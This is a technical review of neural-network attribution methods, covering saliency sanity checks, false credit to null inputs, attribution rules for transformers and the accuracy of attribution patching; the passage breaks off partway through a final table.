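Suppose a fifth of an image's pixels are white, with value 1, and the rest are black, with value 0. Suppose also that the gradients for two networks are replaced by independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. When these are multiplied by the input, black pixels score zero in both maps, and a white pixel's two scores are as likely to differ in sign as to match. On average, the correlation between the maps is therefore zero if the scores keep their signs, but about 0.58 if their absolute values are used.

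In a reply reported by Binder and colleagues, Sundararajan and Taly say that integrated gradients pass the cascading test if the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions, and fail it if the comparison drops them. A saliency map that shows only absolute values hides this difference from the user.

A map with a visible digit is easy to misread, because a bright pixel may score high due to its own value rather than a large weight. The visible digit does not show that the method credits null inputs, since a random network has hardly any and gradient times input would give them zero.

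Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured the effect by leaving out the final multiplication. On an Inception network with random weights, integrated gradients without this step had about half the SSIM of the usual version. They also tested DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP without it, so that the maps showed only the multipliers, and both maps changed when the weights were randomised. They expect the usual form of DeepLIFT to keep the image's structure, as integrated gradients do. DeepSHAP therefore passed the test in a form people don't normally use.

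Random weights can also make the calculation less accurate. Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured how badly integrated gradients scores predict the effect of changing the input. Averaged over ten images, this error rose from 2.8 for the trained network to more than 12 million partway through the cascade. Part of the increase may only reflect larger logits. But the researchers suggest that random weights make the function less smooth, so the usual number of steps along the path gives a poor estimate. Some of the change in the map may then be numerical error. Replacing the ReLUs with a smoother function reduced the error considerably.

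On text, multiplying by the input made little difference. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used BERT, a language model, to classify the sentiment of sentences. Once the weights were random, the maps became dissimilar to the trained model's maps, both with and without the multiplication. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and a word's score is the sum over that list. According to Kokhlikyan and colleagues, positive and negative terms cancel in this sum, which removes the pattern that the input would have left.

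### Passing by competition between labels

Gupta and Arora modify gradient times input so that it passes the tests with randomised weights. They calculate a map for every label. They keep a pixel's score for the chosen label only if it is positive and the pixel's highest across all labels, or negative and its lowest. Otherwise, they set it to zero.

With random weights, all labels are equally likely to have the highest or lowest score at a pixel. If there are 1,000 labels, each has the highest score at about one pixel in 1,000 and the lowest at about one in 1,000, so its map is almost blank. In a trained network, the chosen label usually has a much larger logit than the others, and its map keeps more pixels. On VGG-19, the modified map went almost blank as soon as the last layer was randomised, while the unmodified map still showed the bird. The same modification removed much of the bird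 from LRP maps, and it removed the digit from the map of a network trained on shuffled labels.

This success follows from the design, so it isn't evidence that the scores are right. The competition can also remove credit that a pixel deserves. If a pixel adds 3 to the logit for "cat" and 4 to the logit for "dog", it disappears from the map for "cat", even though the "cat" logit would fall without it.

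### What does passing say about null inputs?

A method can pass a weight-randomisation test and still credit null inputs. In the earlier network f − g + x₃, DeepLIFT gives the null inputs x₁ and x₂ scores of −0.5 and 0.5. If a new weight makes the output f − 2g + x₃, the scores become −2.5 and 1.5. The scores depend on the weights, as the test requires, but the original two are still wrong because null inputs should score zero.

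Attributions sometimes depend on the weights when they shouldn't. Multiplying the two cancelling output weights in the three-unit network by 100 doesn't change the function, but the false credit that guided backpropagation assigns grows with the weights.

A correct attribution map can also fail a randomisation test by staying the same when the weights change. For example, suppose y = w × ReLU(x₁) and a second input has no path to y. For positive x₁, the gradient is (w, 0), which correctly gives the second input no credit. These comparisons usually scale the maps to the same range, and the scaled maps are identical for every positive w.

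So the test cannot show that DeepLIFT or DeepSHAP is free of the errors that finite steps cause. People still draw such conclusions from it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the original cascading test on a new image classifier, found low similarity between the maps, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, although low similarity shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

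### Why noise gets the best score

The similarity measures make matters worse, because a method can improve its result by being noisy. For a small window in two maps A and B, the SSIM is

(2μ_A μ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where μ stands for the average, σ² for the variance and σ_AB for the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the maps are unrelated, σ_AB is zero and the second factor nearly vanishes. Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps with given averages and no negative covariance, those with zero covariance have the lowest expected SSIM. A random number generator would therefore do as well as any method, although it credits null inputs as readily as any others.

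Partial noise also improves a method's test results. Suppose a map consists of a fixed pattern that ignores the weights, plus independent noise with the same variance. If C₂ is negligible, the second factor is about 0.5 instead of 1. With four times as much noise variance, it is about 0.2. Gradients of deep ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, so Binder and colleagues argue that the gradient owes part of its good results to this effect.

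They conclude that the test should only be used to check whether the map responds to the weights, not to rank the methods that pass. The main result against guided backpropagation still holds under this restriction, because noise can explain why the gradient's similarity is low, but not why the similarity of guided maps stays near 1 when the last layer changes.

### What stays the same in a randomised network

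Randomising a layer does not always change the network's output much. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late convolutional layer of ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits before and after remained clearly correlated, because much of the signal bypassed that layer through a skip connection. A correct attribution map should then stay similar too. This objection to the tests is strongest when they randomise a single layer in a network with skip connections. It doesn't apply to the random last layer in VGG-16, and one could check for the problem by reporting the change in the logits along with the change in the map.

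Binder and colleagues' other argument applies to any ReLU network. As described earlier, an input that the early layers ignore stays irrelevant whatever the later layers do. They add that strongly activated regions are likely to matter under random weights as well. For example, a unit might receive input, through random weights with mean zero, from two equally large groups of units, where every activation in the strong group is at least five times as large as any in the weak group. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group has at most about a 6% chance of contributing more.

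One experiment kept VGG-16's original weights up to layer 12, randomised all the weights above it five times, and computed LRP maps. Facial features, a golf ball and the outline of a fish remained visible, while grass and the surface of a lake stayed dark. A map of the layer 12 activations alone had a similar pattern.

By this argument, the randomised network's map may be right to highlight active regions. The trained network's map may still be wrong to do so, because a trained layer can discard an active region, as the last layer did with one input in the earlier example with y₁ and y₂. If a method highlights such a region in both networks, its map is correct for the random network and wrong for the trained one. The test only compares the two maps, so it cannot show which one is wrong.

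Binder and colleagues also doubt that randomising weights from the top layer down measures anything users need, since nobody deploys a network with random upper layers. Randomising from the bottom layer up would at least remove the strong activations that keep the attribution maps similar.

### Does the result depend on the task?

When a picture contains only a single digit, a trained and an untrained network may both respond to the digit, and their saliency maps should then look alike. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) describe this as confounding in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the test uses, so similar maps may be due to the task rather than the method.

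They therefore designed tasks for which the maps of trained and random networks ought to differ:

- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect whether it was missing.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to identify the digit and another to identify the addition, each with 99% accuracy.
- They joined two small photographs from different groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label depended only on the photograph from the first group, and the network reached an accuracy of about 77%.

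The guided maps of the trained networks differed visibly from those of the random networks in all three tasks. With the digits and shapes, the guided maps and the gradient maps both highlighted the object the network had to identify. In the joined photographs, both highlighted only the half that determined the label. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer the gradient over guided backpropagation, and that it may be too weak to distinguish between methods in general.

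Yona and Greenfeld's results refute the claim that guided maps never depend on what a network has learned. They are compatible with Sixt and colleagues' narrower finding, because they compare trained networks with networks in which every layer is random. A network trained to ignore baboons may stop responding to them in its convolutional layers, and guided backpropagation passes no credit through units that are off. The experiments do not show what happens when the early layers respond to both objects and only the last layer discards one. The evidence also consists of example images that readers have to judge by eye.

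### Do people notice from the map that a network is broken?

Adebayo and colleagues included a study with 54 people in their 2020 work. The participants acted as quality testers for a company that sells classifiers of animal photographs. They saw photographs of four dog breeds, the network's predictions and the saliency maps. They then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the network for sale, and gave a reason. The maps came from the gradient, from integrated gradients, or from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. These were the median ratings for three of the networks:

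| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The participants firmly rejected a network with a random top layer because its predicted labels were wrong, and rarely because of the maps. They also relied mainly on the labels when they rejected the network trained with wrong labels.

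The maps were more useful when the network relied on the background. Most participants said the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Even so, their ratings varied widely, and some would still have recommended the network.

Adebayo and colleagues caution that the task may have encouraged people to rely on the labels, and that people might behave differently in a field they know nothing about. The study also left out guided backpropagation and every other method that had failed the weight test, so it provides no evidence on whether a convincing map that is insensitive to the weights would lead people to trust a broken network.

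### Repairing the test

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposed two modified versions of the weight test, and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) develops them further. The later paper accepts that a map should respond to the weights, but identifies flaws in the order in which the original test randomises the layers and in its choice of similarity measure.

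The first version, Smooth MPRT (for "model parameter randomisation test"), uses sampling to reduce the influence of noise, so a method should gain less from noisy maps. The second, Efficient MPRT, randomises all the weights at once and checks whether the map becomes more complex. It therefore needs neither a similarity measure nor an order in which to randomise the layers. Hedström et al. report that both versions made the test results more reliable.

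Neither version checks the scores of null inputs. Randomising all the weights at once also doesn't show which layers a method ignores, and that was the most informative result about guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation might even pass the test. Nie and colleagues found that trained convolutional layers remove some of the background from its maps, so random weights could restore it and make the maps more complex. This is an inference from their experiments, not a reported result.

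Binder and colleagues suggest restricting the comparison to inputs that the unchanged layers respond to, and excluding whatever passes through skip connections. They acknowledge that both changes are hard to define in general or must be adapted to a particular architecture, so the test would no longer apply to every network in the same way. Gupta and Arora call for checks that disrupt the network less than randomising a layer or shuffling the labels does.

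*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the original tests, with both weight and label randomisation, to networks that locate objects in an image. In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey list failed randomisation tests among several common problems of attribution methods, which they trace to the assumptions behind each method. A more direct test for false credit would change the weights without changing the function, for example by adding two units that cancel each other out. Any change in the map would then be an error, whatever the correct scores are.

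## Do the same errors occur in transformers?

Most of the evidence so far comes from convolutional image networks. Current language models and many image classifiers are transformers, which split their input into tokens (pieces of words or patches of an image) and represent each token as a list of numbers. In every layer, attention heads move information between tokens. A head compares one token's "query" with every token's "key" to get matching scores. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the tokens' "values". A feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Layer normalisation rescales the numbers between these steps.

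The feed-forward parts of a transformer consist of weighted sums and nonlinear functions, so they can contain the same cancelling units as the earlier examples. Rules that drop negative signals or use finite steps can therefore credit a null input there too. Attention and normalisation also multiply or divide one signal by another, which ReLU networks do not do. The plain gradient misplaces credit in new ways at these operations. It still gives null inputs zero credit, but several of the proposed repairs do not.

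### Products, normalisation and softmax

For y = a × v with a = 3 and v = 2, the output is 6. The gradient is 2 for a and 3 for v, so gradient times input gives each factor a score of 6, and the scores add up to 12. *LibraGrad* proves that this doubling happens for any product of two parts that would each satisfy completeness alone, when credit assigned to biases is included. The doubling also distorts comparisons with the rest of the network. If another path adds r = 6, the product supplies half of the output of 12, but its factors receive two thirds of the credit (12 of 18).

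In an attention head, the attention weights and the values both depend on the tokens. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) derives the attribution error this causes, which depends on how strongly the matching scores and the tokens' values vary together. Some heads can therefore get too much credit and others too little.

Layer normalisation subtracts the average from a list of numbers and divides by the standard deviation. Doubling all the numbers also doubles the standard deviation, so the output stays the same. Gradient times input gives scores that add up to the rate at which the output changes when all the inputs are scaled together, which is zero here. For example, the list (2, 1, 0) has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.82, so the first output is 1.22. The three inputs get scores of 0.41, −0.41 and 0 for that output. In practice, the divisor includes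 a small constant ε to prevent division by zero, and Ali and colleagues show that a fraction ε/(ε + variance) of the credit remains. With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, that is about a millionth. When they added up the scores for a transformer that classifies handwritten digits, the totals were almost anticorrelated with the model's output.

When one matching score is far above the rest, the softmax is nearly flat, and the gradient gives almost no credit to the queries and keys that produced the attention weights. Such attention is called saturated. With two tokens and a difference of 10 between their scores, the first gets a weight of 0.99995, and the slope of this weight with respect to the difference is only 0.00005. If a change in the key lowered the difference by 20, the weight would fall almost to zero, but the gradient predicts a drop of about 0.001.

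### Rules that restore the totals

Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights and the divisor of layer normalisation as constants during the backward pass. Both operations then become weighted sums, which LRP can handle. In the example with (2, 1, 0), the scores become 1.63, −0.41 and 0, which add up to the output of 1.22. However, a token gets no credit from a head for directing its attention. For example, a query that decides whether the head reads a value of 5 or 0 gets a score of zero, even though it determines the result.

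*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) splits the credit for each product equally, so the attention weights get half. It passes this half through the softmax using the softmax's ordinary slope and assigns the remainder to a bias term. This doesn't help when attention is saturated, because the slope is then close to zero and nearly all of that half goes to the bias term.

*LibraGrad* makes similar changes to the gradient itself, so that other methods can use it. GELU and SiLU, two smooth alternatives to the ReLU, multiply their input by a gate between 0 and 1, and the method treats that gate as a constant. The main differences between the rules are:

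| Operation | Gradient times input | Conservative propagation (Ali) | AttnLRP | LibraGrad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention weight times value | Whole output to each | All to the value | Half to each | All to the value |
| Softmax | Ordinary slope | Passes nothing | Ordinary slope, rest to a bias | Passes nothing |
| Layer normalisation | Total near zero | Constant divisor | Constant divisor | Constant divisor |
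| GELU or SiLU | Ordinary slope | Ordinary slope | Passes everything | Constant gate |

To test the rules, Ali and colleagues started with an empty sentence, added words in order of their scores, and measured how quickly the model became confident in the correct class. On short film reviews, gradient times input got 0.847 and a random order got 0.664. The attention rule alone raised the result to 0.855, the normalisation rule alone to 0.907, and both together to 0.908, so almost all of the gain came from the normalisation rule. On two of the nine datasets, the attention rule alone did slightly worse than using neither rule.

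Achtibat and colleagues removed tokens from most to least important, then from least to most important, and measured the gap between the two curves (larger is better). When the language model Llama 2 predicted words in Wikipedia articles, the gap was 0.18 for gradient times input, 4.05 for integrated gradients, 7.85 for conservative propagation and 10.93 for AttnLRP. On an image transformer, conservative propagation scored 2.53. Adding the γ rule, which favours positive contributions, raised its score to 6.06, and AttnLRP with the same rule scored 6.19. Most of the improvement on images therefore came from the γ rule, which gives x₂ false credit in the three-unit network.

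The results for LibraGrad are uneven. When its developers deleted the highest-scoring parts of images first, LibraGrad raised the average result for FullGrad+ on four datasets from 48.1 to 62.8, but raised the average for gradient times input only from 37.0 to 38.1. On one of the four, a set of X-rays, the result for gradient times input fell from 25.5 to 21.6, although the developers describe the improvement as universal.

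### How the repairs can credit null inputs

These rules block or rescale parts of the gradient, so the ordinary chain rule no longer guarantees that null inputs get zero. Consider

y = q + a × v − v × a

where the first factor in each product acts as the attention weight. (Real attention weights lie between 0 and 1, but the arithmetic is the same.) The products cancel, so a and v are null inputs, and the plain gradient gives them zero. A rule that treats the weights as constants assigns the first product to v and the second to a. At a = 3 and v = 2, v gets 6 and a gets −6.

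Splitting products equally solves this case, because each input gets 3 from the first product and −3 from the second. With three factors, the problem returns:

y = q + (a × b) × c − a × (b × c)

In the first product, c gets half of the credit and a and b get a quarter each. In the second, a gets half and b and c get a quarter each. At (1, 2, 4), both products are 8, so a scores 2 − 4 = −2 and c scores 4 − 2 = 2, even though all three inputs are null. As with the finite-difference chain rule, the scores depend on how the network arranges the calculation, and checking completeness doesn't reveal the error.

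Layer normalisation turns the list (x, −x) into (1, −1) for practically any positive x. The gradient gives x nearly zero credit, while the repaired normalisation rule credits it with the whole first output. Which answer is right depends on the reference value that x is compared with. Raising x from 0, where ε keeps the output at zero, produces the output, but changing x from one positive value to another makes almost no difference. The "collapse" of credit is therefore an error only if zero is a sensible reference.

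Nobody knows how often trained transformers contain cancelling products like these. None of the three papers reports a test on inputs known to be null. Their tests remove tokens or compare the scores with human annotations. For example, Achtibat and colleagues checked whether the highest-scoring token in a text belonged to the marked answer to a question, but they acknowledge that a model may also use words outside the answer.

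### Estimating the effect of an internal component

Researchers who study language models often want to score attention heads or individual units instead of words. They can test these components directly with activation patching, which uses two similar prompts, such as one about Barcelona and Spain and one about Beijing and China. They run the model on the first prompt, replace one component's activation with its value from the second prompt, and recompute everything after it. If the output doesn't change, the component is irrelevant to the difference between the prompts.

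Each replacement requires another run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives 2.7 billion neurons to test in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (activation on second prompt − activation on first prompt) × gradient on first prompt

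This is gradient times input applied to internal components, with the second prompt as the reference and the sign reversed.

The estimate can credit a component even when replacing it doesn't change the output. Suppose a component p contributes p² to the output, and p is 1 on the first prompt and −1 on the second. Replacing 1 with −1 leaves p² unchanged, but the slope at p = 1 is 2 and the change in p is −2, so the estimated effect is −4.

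Kramár and colleagues studied the opposite error, missed components, in Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Many of the missed components were queries and keys in saturated attention. Recalculating the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the later steps recovered many of them.

The second cause is cancellation. If a component adds 1 to the output directly and subtracts 0.9 through later layers, its real effect is 0.1. An error that turns the 0.9 into 1 makes the estimate zero. Similarly, if the component really subtracted 1, an error that turned it into 0.9 would credit a component with no net effect. Kramár and colleagues therefore block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Two of the three worst misses that this corrected had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects,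 which fits the explanation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

Like guided backpropagation, this correction prevents opposite signals from cancelling. In a 12-layer model, a component with a direct effect of 1 and an effect of −1 through a single later layer would get a score of 1/11, even though replacing it would change nothing. Kramár and colleagues did not measure how often such false credit occurs, because they intend users to test the highest-scoring components by actually replacing them.

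### How far are the estimates from real replacements?

In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared the estimated and real effects of replacing activations in eight models. They used 100 pairs of prompts in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. For the outputs of the feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Large, attribution patching's estimates had a correlation of 0.006 with the real effects. Replacing the gradient with coefficients from LRP rules for transformers raised the correlation to 0.956. Ashkan Khakzar, who worked on the null patches, also helped develop this method.

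It isn't clear which of the rules produced the improvement. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that attribution patching was about as inaccurate in a version of GPT-2 Small without layer normalisation, which had seemed a likely cause of the errors. That experiment replaced activations in the residual stream, the running total for each token that every layer adds its output to. The normalisation rule may matter less in attribution patching than in the tests on film reviews because, as Kramár and colleagues note, activations from two prompts are likely to have similar sizes.

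Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, examined 14 combinations of model and task, using models with up to 9 billion parameters. They took the five components with the largest real effects and expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of real effects. For attribution patching, it ranged from 7.4% to 68.7%. They traced most of the error to the way later layers respond to the replacement, and added a second-order term:

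½ × (change in activation)² × curvature

In the example with p², the curvature is 2 and the term is 4, which corrects the estimate from −4 to the true effect of 0. When the change is large, the correction can overshoot, so they also divided it into several smaller steps. Four of their results show how much this varies (errors in per cent):

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One corrected step | Five corrected steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
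| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, naming the recipient | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, naming the recipient | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| GPT-2, comparing numbers | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, recalling facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |

The 41% error in the last row is puzzling. When only one component changes, completeness means that integrated gradients must equal the real effect with enough steps. An error this large after ten steps suggests either that the output changes very unevenly along the path or that the two calculations measured slightly different things.

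Errors also affect which components researchers select. One attention head in GPT-2 that detects repeated names ranked 7th by its real effect but 27th by attribution patching. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the test error on GPT-2, so the average error can be small even when a few components have large errors.

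None of these comparisons measures how often attribution patching credits a component that has no effect. A correlation combines all kinds of error, and an average over the five most important components leaves out the irrelevant ones. The closest figure is from the number task on GPT-2, where Zhang and Wang found that attribution patching's five highest-scoring heads overlapped with the true top five by 70.1%. About three in ten of the selected heads were therefore outside the true top five, though they may still have had some effect.

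Results from one transformer may not carry over to another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. For one of them, π0.5, the correlation between the effects estimated by attribution patching and the real effects was 0.089, which is not statistically significant. Attribution patching estimated that changing the direction in the instruction would have the largest positive effect of all the changes tested, but the real effect was negative.

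## How can false credit be avoided or caught?

One way to avoid false credit is to use a method whose scores depend only on the function the network computes, such as integrated gradients or Shapley values. These methods take more computation than a single backward pass and have other weaknesses. The other way is to keep a fast method and test the inputs it credits. These tests are also useful with the slower methods, because people often infer more from a correct score than it supports.

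### Integrated gradients

A null input has a gradient of zero wherever the gradient exists, so integrated gradients give it a score of zero however few steps the calculation uses. Using too few steps distorts only the scores of inputs that affect the output. For example, ReLU(20x − 19) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0.95 to 1. The gradients at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are all zero, so a calculation that uses these five steps gives x no credit for an output of 1. Comparing the sum of the scores with the change in output reveals this error, and more steps remove it.

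The guarantee can fail if the path runs along the kink of a ReLU. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) note in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that even completeness is proven only under conditions, such as the function being differentiable at almost every point of the path. The first section's example, ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) − u with u = x₁ − x₂, can violate this condition. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), u stays at 0, where software reports a gradient of −1 with respect to u, so the two null inputs get scores of −1 and 1. A slightly different reference, such as (0, 0.1), avoids this.

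Null patches are less protected from false credit, because integrated gradients also uses values between the reference and the input. Suppose the output is q + q × p × (1 − p), where p and q are both 1 and their reference values are 0. Replacing p with 0 leaves the output unchanged whether or not q is present, so p is null. But p does affect the output at values between 0 and 1, and integrated gradients gives it a score of −1/6, while its Shapley value is zero.

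The choice of reference causes more trouble in practice, as earlier examples showed. Computing the scores with several references shows which inputs' credit depends on the reference chosen.

Another option, between DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, is to divide the path from the reference to the input into several steps, apply DeepLIFT to each, and add the scores. Sarpong and Commey report that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule converges to integrated gradients as the steps between inputs become small. In the earlier network f − g, three equal steps reduce the false scores of −0.5 and 0.5 to zero, because the first-layer unit that switches on does so at the end of the first step. In a larger network, some error would usually remain, but a score that shrinks as the number of steps grows is a sign of false credit.

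### Sampled Shapley values

To estimate Shapley values by sampling, one puts the inputs in a random order, switches them on one at a time and records each change in the output. A null input never changes the output, whatever the order, so its estimate is exactly zero after a single sample, and only the estimates for the other inputs have sampling error.

Some estimators can still credit an irrelevant input when they sample only some of the subsets. KernelSHAP, for example, fits all the scores together by regression and forces them to add up to the total change. Suppose the function is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), the input is (1, 1, 1) and the reference is zero, so x₃ has no effect. If the sample contains only the subsets {x₁} and {x₂}, the output is 0 for both, so the regression gives x₁ and x₂ a score of 0 and x₃ the entire output of 1. With all subsets, it gives the correct scores, (1/2, 1/2, 0).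 Ancona and colleagues also say that the penalty term in KernelSHAP's regression biases its estimates.

The main drawback is the number of runs required. According to Ancona and colleagues, exact values are feasible only up to about 20 to 25 inputs, and sampling takes thousands of runs as the number of inputs grows. Scoring a few patches instead of thousands of pixels makes the calculation feasible but gives less detail. The runs also use partly erased images, which were not in the network's training data.

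Conditional Shapley values avoid such images by filling in absent inputs with values that fit the others, but they can credit an input the function never uses, as in the first section. They also don't reliably rank two correlated features by importance. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) measures how often the ranking of two such features flips. When the features had equal effects, the rate was near 50% for both ordinary SHAP and the software mode meant to account for the correlation. When the effects differed slightly, the rate was 47.9% for ordinary SHAP and 33.7% for the correlation mode, which is still unstable. According to the paper, that mode does not exactly implement conditional SHAP.

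### Maps from deep layers and removal masks

GradCAM did well on the null patches, but it assumes that a position in a deep layer corresponds to the same position in the image. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this assumption "a huge leap of trust", but also notes that convolutional networks preserve location.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested GradCAM and related methods on a network that cannot use part of the image. They modified a VGG16 so that its first dense layer ignores the bottom 9 of the 14 rows in the last convolutional layer, and trained it on ImageNet to a top-5 accuracy of 87.0%. They then gave it images with one object in the part it can use and another of the same class in the part it cannot. Most of the methods highlighted a large portion of the part the network cannot use.

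The averaging described earlier causes this false credit. HiResCAM doesn't average, and it is the only method the paper describes that avoids the problem. The paper also proves that, in a random network with more than 20 filters, GradCAM's expected score is positive in an invisible region. This result is weaker than it sounds because GradCAM replaces negative totals with zero. In the random network, the total is as likely to be negative as positive, so the average after this replacement has to be positive.

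The design of the network also shows how coarse a deep map is. The dense layer ignores 64% of the map's rows, but only a strip of 54 pixels, or 24% of the image, has no influence on the output. The other five rows receive input from the remaining 76% of the image. Even when HiResCAM finds the right rows, it doesn't show which pixels in that area mattered.

Extremal perturbation gave the null patches the least credit, but it tends to find only one of two sufficient features. Deleting the region it finds and searching again can reveal the other. In the colour-counting network of Zhang and colleagues, the regions found by extremal perturbation included most of the pixels that raised the output, but also some that did not.

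### Testing the credited inputs

Before testing a score, one has to decide which output it should explain. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) includes a network in which some inputs add the same amount to every logit. These inputs change the logits but not the probabilities. For example, if the logits are 2 + c and 1 + c, the first class has a probability of 0.73 for every value of c. Credit for c is therefore correct if the score should explain the logit, but false if it should explain the probability.

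**Replace the credited inputs, alone and together.** Consider the network

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₃) − ReLU(x₃)

At (1, 1, 1), guided backpropagation gives the scores (0, 0, 1), so it credits only the null input. Replacing one input at a time with 0 does not expose the error, because the output stays at 1 each time and all three inputs look irrelevant. All eight combinations are needed:

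| Other inputs | Output with x₃ = 1 | Output with x₃ = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ and x₂ unchanged | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ set to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ set to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both set to 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two columns are identical, so x₃ makes no difference at these values, while x₁ and x₂ matter together. This method works only for a few groups of inputs, because testing every combination of ten groups takes 1,024 runs for each set of replacement values. It also requires several replacement values, since an input can have the same effect at two values and a different effect between them.

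The way pixels are grouped can also change the result. Zhang and colleagues tested LIME, which gives one score to each region of an image, with three programs for dividing images into regions. LIME failed the test at an F1 threshold of 0.5 with one program, failed only at the stricter threshold of 0.6 with another, and passed at both with the third.

**The next step is to compare the change in output with the score.** If no replacement changes the output but the group's signed scores do not add up to zero, the score is wrong for that comparison, provided the method used the same reference. The comparison is less conclusive for inputs that matter. For example, removing x₁ from the full input above changes nothing, yet its Shapley value of 1/2 is correct. This step finds false credit whatever rule caused it, but it misses effects that appear only at untested values and effects of single pixels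 that cancel within a group.

Another check is to compare a method's attribution maps for two classes. The runs with replaced inputs already provide the logits for every class, so they can reveal a region that affects one class's logit but not the other's. If that region is equally bright in both maps, the maps don't reflect the layers that separate the classes. This check detects the failures of guided backpropagation and the z⁺ rule. It can miss DeepLIFT's errors, which may differ between classes, and a noisy method can pass by chance.

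**Rewiring the network without changing its function can expose attribution errors.** Adding two ReLU units that cancel, as suggested earlier, exposes rules that drop or shrink negative signals. DeepLIFT handles such pairs correctly, so exposing its errors requires changing the order of the calculation, as in f − g.

Such additions prove that a rule can fail, but not that it fails on the parts of the network that training produced. One can test those parts by merging batch normalisation into the preceding convolution. In a trained network, batch normalisation only multiplies by and adds constants, so merging leaves the network's output unchanged, and the attribution scores should stay the same too. The z⁺ rule can fail this test because a negative multiplier turns positive weights into negative ones. DeepLIFT always passes because two linear steps in a row have the same multipliers as the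 merged step, so the test doesn't check how it treats ReLUs.

One way to catch false credit is to **plant a null input**, which is an input known not to affect the output. It has to activate units whose effects cancel or whose output a later layer discards, as in the network of Taimeskhanov and colleagues. A cropped margin or noise added to the training images won't work, for the reasons given earlier. XAI-Units provides small networks with known weights for this purpose, along with matching data and trained versions for comparison.

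Some of its networks contain inputs that are irrelevant only in certain circumstances. Lee and colleagues give the example of a normal temperature, which usually suggests a lower risk of death but means little if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. Temperature is not a null input there, because it would matter without the drug. Their tests also found a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements an attribution method, so planted inputs can help catch programming errors as well as faulty rules. However, planted inputs cannot be used to measure how much false credit the trained network's own inputs receive.

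### When the altered input is unlike the training data

Training determines what a network does on images like those in its training set, but its response to a photograph with a grey square in the middle is largely an accident. Suppose that x₂ lies between 1 and 2 in all the data and the output is

y = q + 5 × ReLU(1 − x₂)

Replacing x₂ with 0 raises the output by 5, which makes x₂ look important, but no value of x₂ that occurs in the data has any effect. The check correctly shows that the function depends on x₂ somewhere. It is misleading only if taken as evidence of what the network uses in ordinary images.

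In Zhang and colleagues' colour network, a method that covers parts of the image passed the test when it filled them with the true background colour but failed when it filled them with black. This dependence on the fill colour can also make removal scores almost useless for ranking attribution methods.

More plausible replacements reduce the problem. Besides zero, Sarpong and Commey list the average of the data, samples from the training set, a blurred copy of the image and, for text, a paraphrase. A replacement that is plausible alone may still not fit the rest of the image. A program that fills the gap to match its surroundings solves this, but it may put back what the test was meant to remove. If it replaces a dog's ear with another ear, the output stays the same and the ear looks irrelevant. Using several kinds of replacement and looking at the altered images helps. If the output changes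 only with one unnatural replacement, that is weak evidence that the network normally uses the region.

### What a correct score cannot tell

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a limit on what anyone can learn from integrated gradients, SHAP, or any other method that is both complete and linear. By "linear" they mean that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function. With one input, completeness then fixes the score as the output minus the output at the reference. Here are four models with x = 2 and a reference of 0:

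| Behaviour near x = 2 | Score of 0 | Score of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flat | 0 | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) |
| Rising | ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(1 − x) − 1 | ReLU(x − 1) |

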